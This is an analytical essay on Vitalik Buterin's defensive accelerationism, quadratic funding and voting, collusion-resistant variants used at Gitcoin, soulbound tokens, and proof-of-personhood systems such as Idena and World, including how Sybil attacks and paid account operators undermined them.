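Nielsen expects it to be very hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Calling a technology offensive whenever one group can use it to kill another would misclassify vaccines, because a group can kill by withholding them. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves. That question has problems too, because people who spread false claims often sincerely believe they are helping.

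Buterin anticipated part of this. He grants that the categories have unclear boundaries but says the same is true of "freedom" and "equality", which people still find useful. Nuclear weapons favor attack, while he counts nuclear power as neutral.

This answer is good enough for a donor, who can fund air filters and avoid the hard cases. It is less useful for judging whether the world as a whole is moving toward defense, because that requires counting the hard cases too. One of Buterin's own examples is a hard case. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. It was defending its coast, but with weapons that attack ships.

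Defenses can also go out of date, so whoever funds defense has to keep funding it. In ancient China, the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasions until armies improved their siege weapons.

### One weak domain

Buterin argued in an interview that a domain where attackers have the advantage need not be a disaster, since strong defenses in other domains can make up for it. Cannons defeated castles, he pointed out, but it isn't clear that war as a whole came to favor the attacker. Readers were not convinced, and asked how good computer security would help against an engineered virus and how anyone could call modern war balanced when some countries have nuclear missiles.

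Buterin's reply seems to work fairly well against tyranny but badly against mass murder. A conqueror has to move an army, feed it and then govern people who resent him, so a strong defense at any of those steps may stop him. An attacker who only wants to kill can pick whichever domain has the weakest defense.

Information may be one of the domains where the case for defensive accelerationism is weaker. The makers of a persuasive AI can test it by checking whether people change their minds. An AI that protects people from manipulation has to tell manipulation from good argument, and people disagree about which is which. Community Notes avoids this problem by looking for agreement between opponents, but many true statements don't have it.

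Nielsen's main concern is what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilization, but that nobody has worked out yet. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only sensible policy is probably to avoid learning them, and d/acc includes no way of doing that. Faster science might even uncover them sooner. Buterin is confident that later technology will fix the problems of earlier technology, but his evidence is smog and the ozone hole, which gave people years to react. Some of his defenses would help against dangers that nobody has predicted. An air filter, for example, removes unknown viruses as well as known ones, but it only helps if the recipe is for something airborne.

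### Who pays for defense?

Even builders who agree with Buterin have to earn a living. Safety is often a public good, so the people who provide it capture little of its value. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers kept almost none of the benefit they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin tells developers to build profitable things but choose them more carefully. Nielsen calls this mainly an appeal to values and asks how Buterin would change the market.

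Buterin partly answers this in the 80,000 Hours interview by arguing that the people who build new technology are far from pure profit-maximizers. Many want to save the world and to be the ones who save it, so he thinks an idea about what to build can redirect them without any law. In 2025 he added proposals that change incentives more directly, including legal liability, which would give companies a financial reason to adopt defenses.

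Buterin also concedes that his conditions make projects harder to fund. A company usually profits by controlling something, and he asks d/acc builders to avoid central points of control. He admitted in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and anti-aging medicines, were proprietary. A project that meets all three conditions therefore often needs a donor.

The best-funded part of d/acc had a very lucky start. During the crypto boom of 2021, Buterin was given a large share of all Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency. He gave many of them to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, expecting it to get at most $25 million for them, but it got $470 million in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. CryptoRelief spent more than half on Covid relief and India's medical infrastructure, and another part went to start Balvi.

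Balvi has paid for air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, and for research on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects air. It has also backed the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, cheap tests, studies of long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Buterin says the effort has greatly improved knowledge of how long Covid works. The program clearly fits his principles, but it was funded by a windfall from a joke currency, which others cannot repeat. Nielsen's question about the market also remains open.

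Results are harder to find than projects. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines, wider recognition that indoor air matters, and zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems. These are mostly signs of activity, and he did not estimate how many infections or attacks had been prevented. In the interview a few months earlier, he had complained that everyone agrees in theory that rooms should have air filters or ultraviolet light, and asked where the effort to install them was.

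His long-term remedy is to pay for open projects through rules that no central authority controls. The best known of them is quadratic funding.

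## Joint work on funding and voting

Quadratic funding is designed for a sponsor, such as a foundation or a city, that has money for public goods but doesn't know which ones people need. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed letting donors guide the spending. Anyone can suggest a project, people give as much as they like, and the sponsor adds money according to a formula.

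If the donors to a project give the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula takes the square root of each gift, adds up the roots and squares the total. When 100 people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. The donors supply $100 of this and the sponsor pays the other $9,900. When one person gives $100, the root is 10, the project receives $100, and the sponsor pays nothing.

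### Why the formula works among strangers

Suppose 100 neighbors each get two cents of benefit from every extra dollar spent on a park. A dollar then produces $2 of benefit, so spending more on the park is worthwhile. But a neighbor who gives a dollar gets only two cents back, so each waits for the others to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it gets worse as the number of people who benefit grows.

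Under quadratic funding, if 100 neighbors each give the same amount to a park, an extra cent from one of them adds about a dollar to its funding. If that dollar is worth two cents to her, she gains by giving more. She stops when the park has so much money that another dollar is worth only one cent to her. When this is true of all 100 neighbors, another dollar is worth a dollar to the whole neighborhood, and any further spending would cost more than it is worth. In the general proof, each donor gives until her benefit from another dollar of funding equals the square root of her donation divided by the sum of the square roots of all donations. These fractions add up to one, so the donors' benefits add up to one dollar.

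Ordinary donations stop far short of the ideal amount, at the point where another dollar is worth only a dollar to the keenest donor. A majority vote follows the median voter, so a project that matters a great deal to a small community may get nothing. Many governments and employers already match donations, but Buterin and colleagues consider their rates largely arbitrary. New York City, for example, matched small gifts to election campaigns at six to one, up to $175. In quadratic funding, a formula sets the rate, which falls as a person gives more. Plurality's *Social Markets* reproduces a Gitcoin display in which a $10 gift would attract a match of $74 and a $1,000 gift a match of $5,000.

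The proof assumes that donors act independently, care only about their own benefit and ignore what the subsidy costs them as taxpayers. It also assumes that wealth is fairly distributed. Since no sponsor has unlimited money, Buterin and colleagues offer a version in which the sponsor pays only a fraction of the full subsidy. If that fraction is a tenth, funding stops when the last dollar is still worth about $10 to everyone together. Projects then get too little, but one that benefits thousands of people still gets far more than it would from ordinary donations. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a similar solution at Gitcoin, which sets a pool for each round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and scales all the subsidies to fit.

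### Two friends and a fake project

Donors can exploit the formula by coordinating. Suppose two friends set up a project that does nothing except pay them, and each gives it $1,000. The project receives (√1,000 + √1,000)² = $4,000, so they get back $2,000 more than they put in. If each gives $1 million, they gain $2 million. If the pool is fixed, they can still take nearly all of it by giving enough, leaving almost nothing for honest projects.

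One person with several accounts can do the same. In the inventors' example, the sponsor pays a tenth of the full subsidy, and someone who poses as 20 people and gives $1 from each account spends $20 and collects at least $40.

They expected large conspiracies of real people to be less stable. In their example, again with the sponsor paying a tenth, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that receives $1 million and divides it among them. Each member gets $10,000 back. A member who secretly gives nothing lowers everyone's payout to $9,801 but saves $1,000, so she ends up $801 better off. If enough members do this, the scheme collapses.

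That is reassuring only while the subsidy is small. If the sponsor pays more than half of the full subsidy, a member who drops out loses more from the shared payout than she saves. The argument also doesn't apply to one person with 100 accounts, who has no partners to drop out.

Buterin and colleagues therefore recommended identity checks, audits of small groups that draw a lot of money, and perhaps negative contributions, which Gitcoin later tried in its fifth round. They also noticed that quadratic funding, which they wanted to help communities form, works as intended only among people who don't already have strong ties outside it, and none of these measures removes that paradox.

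### Buterin's limit on pairs

Buterin's repair begins with another way to calculate the same subsidy. Each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts, and the sponsor pays the sum over all pairs. If 100 people give $1 each, there are 4,950 pairs, each pair adds $2, and the total is the same $9,900 as before.

This makes it possible to treat some pairs differently from others. Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, reduced the subsidy for pairs who already seem to act together, and took their giving to the same projects as the evidence. He multiplied each pair's subsidy by

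M / (M + T)

Here T measures how much the two give to the same projects, and the sponsor chooses M. T is the square root of the product of their gifts to each project, summed over all projects. A pair whose gifts overlap little keeps nearly all of its subsidy. A pair's total subsidy stays below 2M, however much the two give to the same projects.

Suppose M is $100. The two friends who each put $1,000 into their fake project now draw about $182 instead of $2,000. If each gives $1 million, they draw just under $200.

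But a limit on each pair doesn't stop an attacker from making more pairs. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and can draw up to $9,000, while 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and can draw up to $990,000. The most that k accounts can take is k(k − 1)M, which grows roughly with the square of their number. Buterin wrote in 2024 that it should ideally grow only in proportion to the number of accounts, and he called finding such a mechanism an open research problem. Pairwise funding still relies heavily on checking that accounts belong to different people. In 2019, Buterin suggested giving a lower M to accounts with weaker proof of identity.

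A reader of the 2019 post asked about people who sincerely support every climate project and would therefore look like conspirators. Buterin admitted that his rule is harder on strong preferences than the original formula, but he thought close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have social pressure, or even taxes, to organize themselves. He added that climate projects might benefit, since their supporters come from very different backgrounds.

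Another reader described two conspirators who never give to the same project. Each runs a publicity campaign for a fake project, and donations from the strangers they fool bring in the subsidy. Buterin doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a real public good from a fake one that has convinced just as many people. As one partial remedy, he mentioned refunding some of a donor's money years later if people still thought the project had been a good idea.

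### Votes that move together

Quadratic voting has the same weakness because it uses the same mathematics. Each voter has a budget of credits, and the number of votes she casts on an issue is the square root of the credits she spends on it. An issue's vote total is therefore the square root of what quadratic funding would pay if the credits were dollars, so a fix for one rule can carry over to the other.

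In Plurality's *⿻ Voting*, Weyl and Tang explain the correlation discount with an argument from the statistician Lionel Penrose. If 10,000 people vote by tossing coins, the yes and no votes mostly cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 100, the square root of 10,000. A bloc of 100 people who always vote the same way is therefore about as strong as the 10,000 independent voters. Weyl and Tang conclude that N fully correlated votes should count as only √N votes, while independent votes should add up. Under this rule, the votes of 10,000 party loyalists would count as 100. Most real groups are only partly correlated, so Weyl and Tang suggest partial discounts that depend on how closely voters are connected.

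Weyl and Tang warn that the square-root rule is best only when each bloc is perfectly united and has no ties to any other. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, asked how many votes to give the delegates of groups of different sizes so that every individual has equal influence. They found that the weights should follow the square root of group size if all voters have independent preferences. But when opinion divides along group lines, the fair weights soon become proportional to size, even though Weyl and Tang most want to discount groups whose members think alike.

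The disagreement comes from different views of what a vote should measure. A commenter on Buterin's 2019 post distinguished between using voters as "pain sensors" and as "decision makers." Weyl's argument from Condorcet's theorem supports the discount when a town asks whether a bridge is safe. If the town asks how many people a new road would harm, discounting the votes of 1,000 neighbors who all object would hide most of the harm. Most political votes involve both kinds of question.

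### Five voters and four issues

Buterin's version of the discount uses only the information on the ballots. People vote on several issues at once, and each pair of voters shares one vote, which is split equally among the issues on which they agree.

In his example, five people vote on four issues. On issue C, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote YES, while David and Eve vote NO. An ordinary count gives YES a 3–2 win. The pairs who agree about C contribute as follows:

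| Pair | Issues on which they agree | Contribution to issue C |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 4 | 1/4 for YES |
| Alice and Charlie | 3 | 1/3 for YES |
| Bob and Charlie | 3 | 1/3 for YES |
| David and Eve | 1 | 1 for NO |

The other six pairs disagree about C, so they contribute nothing to it. YES gets 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12 of a vote and NO gets a full vote, so NO wins. David and Eve carry more weight because they agree on nothing else.

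But Charlie can change the result without changing his vote on C. If he switches sides on one of the other two issues where he agrees with Alice and Bob, he will agree with each of them on only two issues. The three pairs then give YES 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1¼ votes, so Charlie wins on C by changing his vote on an issue that may matter less to him.

Buterin expects the owner of 100 accounts to make them all vote the same way, because that best serves the owner's aims, and so to get the lowest weight. This seems right for an owner who cares about every issue, but one who cares about only one issue can vary the accounts' votes on the others without giving up much.

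### Theft or friendship

Buterin began by asking how much a coordinated attack could extract from the pool, a question that Weyl and his coauthors think is too narrow. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (2023), a summary of their longer 2022 paper "Beyond Collusion Resistance," Miller, Weyl and Erichsen point out that the proof behind quadratic funding fails even when "weakly coordinated normal human beings" use it. The mathematics is the same whether people plan a fraud or just care about each other, so all three would favor projects with diverse supporters even if nobody is cheating.

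Miller, Weyl and Kanich later proved that quadratic funding pays too much if even one donor cares about another person's benefit. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits one person with many friends, who get nothing from it but donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project receives the whole pool without anyone cheating, although the other project would do twice as much good.

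Weyl and Tang call quadratic funding plural because it raises small contributions "across social distance," but the plain formula does not measure social distance. It pays $10,000 whether 100 strangers or 100 members of the same choir give $1 each. Buterin's pairwise rule would reduce the choir's subsidy only if its members gave a lot to the same projects, whereas Weyl would reduce it because they belong to the same choir, so he needs to know who belongs to which group.

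Their reasons are closer than this suggests, because Buterin was already using Weyl's reasoning in 2019. When critics objected that his rule was unfair to like-minded donors, he answered that subsidies should do more for "cross-tribe bridge building" than for cooperation inside a tribe. In practice, they differ mostly over data. Buterin tries to find the ties between people in the votes or donations themselves, while Weyl is willing to use outside data about those ties.

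Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found that Buterin's approach, pairwise discounting, did not meet their technical definition of collusion resistance. Another earlier proposal sometimes used up a donation without adding to the project's funding. They presented a new rule, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, that met several such definitions, but they warned that their results did not rank the mechanisms, because people may want other properties.

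### Measuring ties without inviting disguise

Gitcoin has used a version of the new rule since late 2023. For every possible pair of groups, it totals the donations from people who belong only to the first group and from people who belong only to the second, multiplies the two totals, and takes the square root. The subsidy is the sum of these square roots. If 100 choir members give $1 each, the project gets no subsidy, because all the support comes from one side. If 50 choir members and 50 football players from a separate club give $1 each, the subsidy is $100. If each of the 100 donors is a group of one, the rule becomes the original formula and the subsidy is $9,900. Gitcoin scales these amounts to its pool, so only the ratios between projects matter.

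Identifying the groups is hard. Buterin warns that if a mechanism measured ties from posts on Twitter, people would write posts that made them look independent, perhaps with bots. The Plurality Network, a group of volunteers, built a voting tool that discounts the votes of people who share a workplace or, as a playful start, a political ideology from *Civilization VI*. Nobody can check a person's ideology, though an employer may be able to confirm where they work. The volunteers also mention soulbound tokens as a possible source of data.

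Gitcoin first tried to group donors using public blockchain records of the events they had attended and the organizations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any such records, according to Miller and colleagues. Gitcoin then grouped donors by the exact set of projects they supported. Conspirators could easily cheat this method by all giving a large sum to one project and then each giving small sums to a different set of other projects, which put them in separate groups.

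Gitcoin eventually treated each project as a group. A donor belongs to the group of every project she supports, with a weight equal to the share of her money that goes there. This makes the same disguise more expensive. If each conspirator gives 99% of her money to the shared project and 1% to a decoy that none of the others supports, the shared project gets 1% of the match it would have received under the original quadratic rule. To get half of that match, they would have to give half of their money to decoys. But the subsidy still has no fixed limit, so with enough accounts even the 1% version could be profitable.

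Honest donors can suffer too. One manager of a funding round complained about the effect on people who had watched the same projects deliver year after year and independently reached the same conclusion. Their donations now carried less weight because they agreed. The data show that they gave to the same projects, but not why they did.

### What happened at Gitcoin

The first version at Gitcoin had a stronger guarantee than the present one. Under the original formula, a group that doubles all its gifts doubles its subsidy. Miller and colleagues proved that under their first design, the subsidy would grow only with the square root of what a group gave. But Gitcoin's donors overlapped so much that the rule shrank every donation, and all the projects received nearly equal amounts. People at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out, so Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee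 that had made their first design attractive.

Gitcoin lets the managers of each round choose the old formula, the new rule or a blend of the two. Of 38 rounds since late 2023, 32 used the new rule or a blend, and these gave away about $4 million of the total of about $4.5 million. Miller and colleagues report an 89% adoption rate, which matches the share of the money rather than the share of the rounds (84%).

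They also interviewed eight volunteer managers. Six complained, without prompting, that the old formula favored the most popular projects, and one said some teams were better at marketing than at building. All eight thought the new rule distributed money better. The interviews are useful evidence about whether managers accept the rule, but the group was small, and one of the three researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

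Half of the managers feared the new rule would reduce participation. Under the old formula, a $1 donation might bring in $100, which excited donors and gave projects a reason to recruit them. One manager said the rounds were meant more to build a community than to allocate money perfectly. Two others thought the new rule also helped build community, because it gave donors a reason to look at more projects.

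To test the rule outside Gitcoin, Miller and colleagues simulated 25 donors in five groups who cared about one another to varying degrees. At every level of concern they tried, the new rule came closer to the greatest possible benefit than either quadratic funding or ordinary donations. This held even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom, an important result because real data on social ties will always be rough. But the simulation had only one project and a potentially unlimited pool of funds, and donors could not disguise their groups. It supports Weyl's claim about friendship but does not answer Buterin's question about attackers.

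Other funders in the Ethereum world have moved away from quadratic rules. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum that rewards projects after they have proved useful, used quadratic voting in its first round of awards. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities* (2025), it changed to the mean of voters' choices in the second round and to versions of the median in the third and fourth. A few extreme ballots can hardly move a median. But by the 2018 paper's reasoning, a median, like a majority vote, may give nothing to a project that matters greatly to a minority.

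## Soulbound tokens and the problem of digital identity

Quadratic funding and the correlation discount both depend on knowing which accounts belong to distinct people and which of those people already act together. Blockchains don't normally record either. In 2022, Buterin, Weyl and Ohlhaver proposed that people and institutions record these facts in tokens that nobody can sell.

### Items that players cannot trade

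Buterin's (2022) *Do NFTs need to be bound?*, a translation of his January essay "Soulbound", takes the idea of soulbound tokens from the online game World of Warcraft. Most of the game's very powerful items become "soulbound" when a player picks them up, so she can't sell them or give them away. To get one, she usually has to finish a complex quest or defeat a powerful monster, often with help from other players. Anyone who sees her with the item knows roughly what she did to earn it. If players could buy such items, owning one would only show that a player had money.

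Unlike soulbound tokens, most blockchain tokens can be transferred. Business Insider gave the example of a college that issues degrees as NFTs, tokens that each stand for one particular thing. Graduates could sell them online to people who had never attended.

Buterin also worried about tradable voting rights. Suppose a project gives one vote each to the 1,000 people who helped build it, as tokens they can sell. Many of them have little interest in running the project and will accept a modest price, so a buyer who wants control needs only 501 sellers. Buterin concluded that trade moves votes away from the people most likely to use them well and toward those who most want power. This can happen even if the project hands out the votes fairly at the start.

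### What a Soul contains

Four months later, *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) extended the idea to credit, property and much of social life. The paper calls an account that holds soulbound tokens a *Soul*. Each token records a credential, a membership or a commitment. People can issue tokens to themselves, much as they write their own CVs, but a token carries more weight when it comes from somebody else's Soul. For example, a university could issue tokens to its graduates, and the Ethereum Foundation could issue them to attendees of a developer conference. The issuer may be able to revoke a token later.

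A Soul doesn't need a legal name, and one person could keep separate Souls for family, work, medicine and politics. Weyl and colleagues expect people to trust an account because of its history. An artist could issue a digital print from a Soul that holds many tokens from galleries and art schools, while a forger's new account would have no comparable history. The researchers hope that once fakes become too good to spot, people will judge photographs the same way, by looking at who vouches for the photographer.

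The design follows Simmel's picture of a person as an intersection of groups. An ordinary blockchain account shows what its owner has, while a Soul would also show which groups she belongs to.

### Loans, lost keys, votes and leases

Crypto lenders usually demand collateral worth more than the loan. Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, explains that they do so because they have no equivalent of a credit score or bank record for judging whether to trust a borrower. She calls this a setback for an industry that promises to serve people without bank accounts.

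Weyl and colleagues want reputation to replace collateral in lending. A lender would look at a borrower's tokens for education, work and past rentals, then record the loan as another token in her Soul, the account that holds them. She couldn't sell or hide that token. When she repaid, the lender would replace it with proof of repayment. If she disappeared and opened a new account, she would have no reputation and could not easily borrow again. Weyl and colleagues would like much of this lending to happen inside communities, modeled on Muhammad Yunus's Grameen Bank, where borrowers support one another's debts.

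The threat of losing a reputation deters default only when the reputation is worth more than the loan. A lender who knows a borrower only by a pseudonym can't sue for repayment, as a bank could. The scheme therefore makes most sense for small loans among people who already know each other, which is roughly where Weyl and colleagues expect it to start. They also criticize credit scores for penalizing minorities and poor people who have little recorded history, but a newcomer with an empty Soul would have the same trouble.

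Another use is recovering a lost account. Whoever has an account's private key, a secret number, controls the account, and an owner who loses the key can lose everything in it. Some wallets already let people choose guardians, a majority of whom can replace the key. But guardians can die or lose touch, and if they all know each other they can conspire. Under *community recovery*, the software would instead pick a random set of the groups recorded in the Soul. Members from a large enough majority of those groups would have to agree to the recovery, after checking in conversation or in person that the request came from the owner. For example, an impostor might have to fool people from the owner's workplace, church and chess club.

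Weyl and colleagues also use community recovery to answer the objection that people will sell whole accounts. Software that blocks token transfers can't stop an owner from handing over her key. But a seller could later recover the account through her communities and keep the buyer's money, so a sensible buyer wouldn't pay much. Community recovery is hard to start, because it is safe only for people with tokens from many communities, and people have little reason to keep valuable tokens in an account they can't recover. Weyl and colleagues suggest beginning with tokens that an employer or a club can cancel and reissue when the holder loses her key.

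"Decentralized Society: Finding Web3's Soul" proposes several ways to defend votes against Sybil attacks. An organization could examine the tokens in each Soul to separate people from probable bots, or require a special token that proves personhood. It could also apply a correlation discount, which gives less weight to votes from Souls whose shared tokens suggest shared ties. The paper also suggests giving extra votes to people with degrees, licenses and other reputable credentials, which is hard to reconcile with the plurality program's aim of renewing democracy.

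Tokens could also divide ownership. Roman law distinguished the rights to use a thing, to consume or destroy it, and to profit from it. A tenant has part of the first right and almost none of the others, but an ordinary crypto token usually transfers all three together. A soulbound token could let a neighbor use somebody's backyard without letting him pass the permission on. Members of a data cooperative could use such tokens to vote on which researchers see their records. Weyl and colleagues also imagine immigrants and adolescents gaining political influence gradually, as their ties spread beyond family and neighborhood, instead of all at once at a fixed age or after a fixed period of residence.

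### Public records and social credit

Barrett (2022), in *Your whole identity could soon live in 'Soulbound tokens' on web3*, described the tokens as a "permanent record of merits and attributes" stored in private wallets. "Permanent" is partly right. An issuer can revoke a token, but the blockchain keeps its old entries, and anyone may have copied them. "Private" is misleading, because in Weyl and colleagues' basic design everyone can see what a Soul holds. They chose it because it was easy to build, and they admit that putting every token on a blockchain would probably reveal too much for many purposes. Even separate Souls for work and medicine could be easy to link.

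They offer several technical remedies. A Soul could hold only a *hash* of the data, a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can practically convert back. The owner would choose when to show the original. A zero-knowledge proof would let her show that she is an adult Canadian with an economics degree without giving her name.

Another method prevents the recipient of a proof from using it to convince anyone else. Suppose Amma proves to Bob that "either I have this credential or I have Bob's secret key." Bob knows he didn't make the proof, so he concludes that Amma has the credential. If he forwards the proof to Cuifen, she can't tell whether Amma has the credential, because Bob could have made the proof with his own key.

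Privacy is harder to preserve when a use of soulbound tokens depends on unfavorable information. A borrower who decides alone what to reveal will show her degree and hide her debts. Two voters whose votes would count for less because they share an employer will hide that connection. Weyl and colleagues therefore reject giving holders sole control over what others see, and they propose "negative reputation", which a Soul's owner cannot leave out. A smart contract would add unpaid loans and complaints to the owner's private data, and any proof that omitted them would be visibly incomplete.

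Lenders need something like this, but a government that wanted to grade its citizens would need it too. Weyl and colleagues foresee much of the danger. They write that officials could use the tokens to restrict migration, attackers could use them to choose targets, and lenders could automate discrimination against disfavored groups. They argue, however, that credit scores and platform algorithms are already opaque and come from central authorities, whereas tokens would come from many issuers, and people could see discrimination and contest it.

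The reply works better against credit bureaus than against social pressure. Being able to see discrimination helps its victims where a law against it is enforced. Elsewhere, a landlord who can see applicants' memberships can exclude people more accurately. The paper's design has no central scorekeeper, but it does not stop a powerful employer or ministry from reading everybody's tokens and calculating a score.

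People might also cheat. A conference could sell attendance tokens, and a bot could bribe its way to enough tokens to pass as a person. Weyl and colleagues consider whether the incentives might balance, since people want tokens for access but avoid them to escape the discount, and they call it naive to rely on that. They suggest starting with groups whose members meet repeatedly, such as churches and workplaces. Conference guests could confirm one another's attendance, so that a cheat would have to bribe many people instead of one organizer. Cryptography could make some statements impossible to prove to a third party, so a briber could not check that he got what he paid for.

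### What people built

People have downloaded *Decentralized Society* more than 82,000 times from SSRN, a site for working papers. The downloads are a measure of interest in the idea but give little evidence of its use. Gitcoin's experience is better evidence, because too few donors there had public records of events and memberships for the funding rule to use.

Gitcoin also started a service now called Human Passport. According to IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, the service combines many weak signals from ordinary websites and blockchains into one score, which grant programs use to resist Sybil attacks. The score helps a program judge whether an account belongs to a real person, but not which donors belong to the same choir. So Gitcoin has taken the part of the plan that counts people further than the part that records their relationships.

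### Paying people to prove they are people

*Proof of personhood* refers to methods of showing that an account belongs to one real, distinct human. Weyl and colleagues doubted its value in 2022. They argued that unless nearly everyone on earth registers, an attacker can recruit people who don't care about the system as Sybils, who differ from bots mainly in costing slightly more.

This had already happened on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that was meant to give each person one vote and one share of the rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied its records up to May 2022.

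Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's users logged in at the same moment and solved six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed photographs that told a story in one order but not in another. The tests were simultaneous because one person can't easily take two at once. A few quick people may have managed two or three accounts, though the evidence is anecdotal. The puzzles kept bots out for the whole period, although Ohlhaver and colleagues warned that later AI models might solve them.

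Idena also had a defense, similar to community recovery, against the sale of accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked the seller withdrawing it right after the sale. This largely worked during the study period, so outsiders instead took control of accounts by paying people to keep taking the tests.

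The first evidence was a pattern of payments in which groups of accounts sent their earnings at the same time to one address, from which the money went to currency exchanges. Then modified copies of Idena's software turned up that hid users' keys from them. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests, or find others to take them, for pay in local currency. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers. Some of the "puppets" never had their keys, and others had them but didn't understand what they were for.

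| Who, by May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 largest entities, fewer than 0.6% of all entities | at least about 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest | about 19% | about 24% |

The rewards that attracted the operators were small, with a median of $14 per account per round and a low of $1.60. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated typical earnings of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. They calculated that an operator who paid those wages could keep between about $4 and $55 for each hour a participant worked.

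The hourly figures are the least reliable in the study. It calculates them by subtracting an assumed wage, but not the operator's costs, from the reward, and it assumes 15 minutes of work per round. Elsewhere it uses 30 minutes, which would halve the hourly reward.

The word "puppeteer" may also mislead, because some operators said they were offering a service. Members of a pool didn't have to keep a computer running all day or risk losing their status through a failed connection. Families and friends could pool their accounts for the same reason. Voluntary pooling and puppeteering produce identical transfers on a blockchain, so Ohlhaver and colleagues had to rely on private messages, photographs and modified software to tell them apart. One operator's photograph showed children taking the tests, and it isn't clear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game. The concentration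 of accounts is much better established than the number of people who were deceived.

Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman own its currency, while Ohlhaver owns none. Owners have little reason to invent embarrassing facts about their currency, but they do have a reason to justify changes to it, and the study also explains why Idena had to abandon equal rewards for a new design in May 2022.

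Idena is one small network that paid for every test, so other systems might not lose control of the same share of accounts. But Idena verified real humans and a few operators still ended up with much of the power, so its failure had little to do with weak tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a system can't fully separate the Sybil problem from collusion. A person who takes the test but leaves every decision to her employer counts as another participant without adding independent judgment.

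### Eyes, passports and acquaintances

The 2021 talk *Proof of Personhood* gives four tests for proof-of-personhood systems: whether every real person can take part, whether all have equal power, whether the system survives strong attacks, and how much people have to disclose. None of the main methods passes all four.

| Method | Who may be left out | How someone could get extra accounts | Who controls entry |
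|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan, as used by World | People with damaged eyes or no scanner nearby | Artificial copies of eyes | The organization behind the scanners |
| Passport or national ID | Stateless people and those without documents | Several citizenships, or fakes from a hacked or hostile government | Governments |
| Vouching by communities | People with few contacts in the network | Fake or bribed members who vouch for each other | Many separate groups |

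An attacker can get around all of these proof-of-personhood systems by hiring real people. In July 2023, Buterin published a critique of World, then called Worldcoin, and of proof of personhood in general. One problem he raised was that people can sell or rent out their accounts, and something close to renting happened at Idena.

World has the strongest guarantee that each person registers only once, in IPTF's view, but it depends on special hardware called the Orb. World concedes in its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, that determined attackers may fool or compromise the device. Buterin wrote in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that World had over 10 million users, while DL News, reporting on the same essay, gave over 26 million. They may have counted different groups, such as people whose eyes were scanned and people who installed the app.

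Systems based on iris scans or passports can use zero-knowledge proofs in much the same way. A person's phone stores a secret number, s. A public registry stores its hash, H(s), which reveals nothing about s. When she joins an app, her phone hashes s together with the app's name, and the result, H(s, app name), becomes her ID there. The phone then proves that this ID comes from the same secret as some entry in the registry, without showing which entry. If she tries to join again, she gets the same ID, so the app can refuse a second account. Another app sees a different ID and can't match the two.

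Buterin had already recommended such proofs as cyber defense, and he spoke on Devcon's *Proof of personhood panel* (2024), part of the conference's d/acc day. He wrote that wide use of the proofs would at first seem a great victory for d/acc, but he argued that requiring one identity per person causes problems that cryptography cannot remove.

The first problem with allowing one ID per person is that it makes pseudonyms harder to keep. Today an average person can get about five Google accounts and use one for her job and another for opinions that might get her fired. If a social network accepts only one ID per person, she has one account and must choose between those uses. The app's engineers could let her create unlinked IDs for different activities, but Buterin expects companies to prefer a single account per person because it is simpler and suits their business. He thinks people could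 end up with less anonymity in practice than they have now, even though the ID system mathematically hides their names.

Coercion is a worse problem, because anyone who gets hold of the secret s can compute its owner's ID for every app and see everything she has done. Buterin points out that the United States already asks some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and an employer could demand the same of new staff. A more complex design could require the app's help to compute each ID, so that a person couldn't prove which account was hers without that help. This would make coercion harder, but it depends on the app's operator staying in business, and the police could still go to the operator.

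Mistakes also matter more under a one-per-person rule. If passports are the only way to register, a stateless person can't get an account, even with zero-knowledge proofs.

### The price of a second identity

Some cryptographers would give up identity altogether and charge for accounts. The web forum Something Awful once charged $10, which users lost if the moderators banned them. Buterin thinks fees work well in many places but fail when a service wants to reach everybody, including people who can't pay, and in voting, where a fee lets the rich buy influence in proportion to their money.

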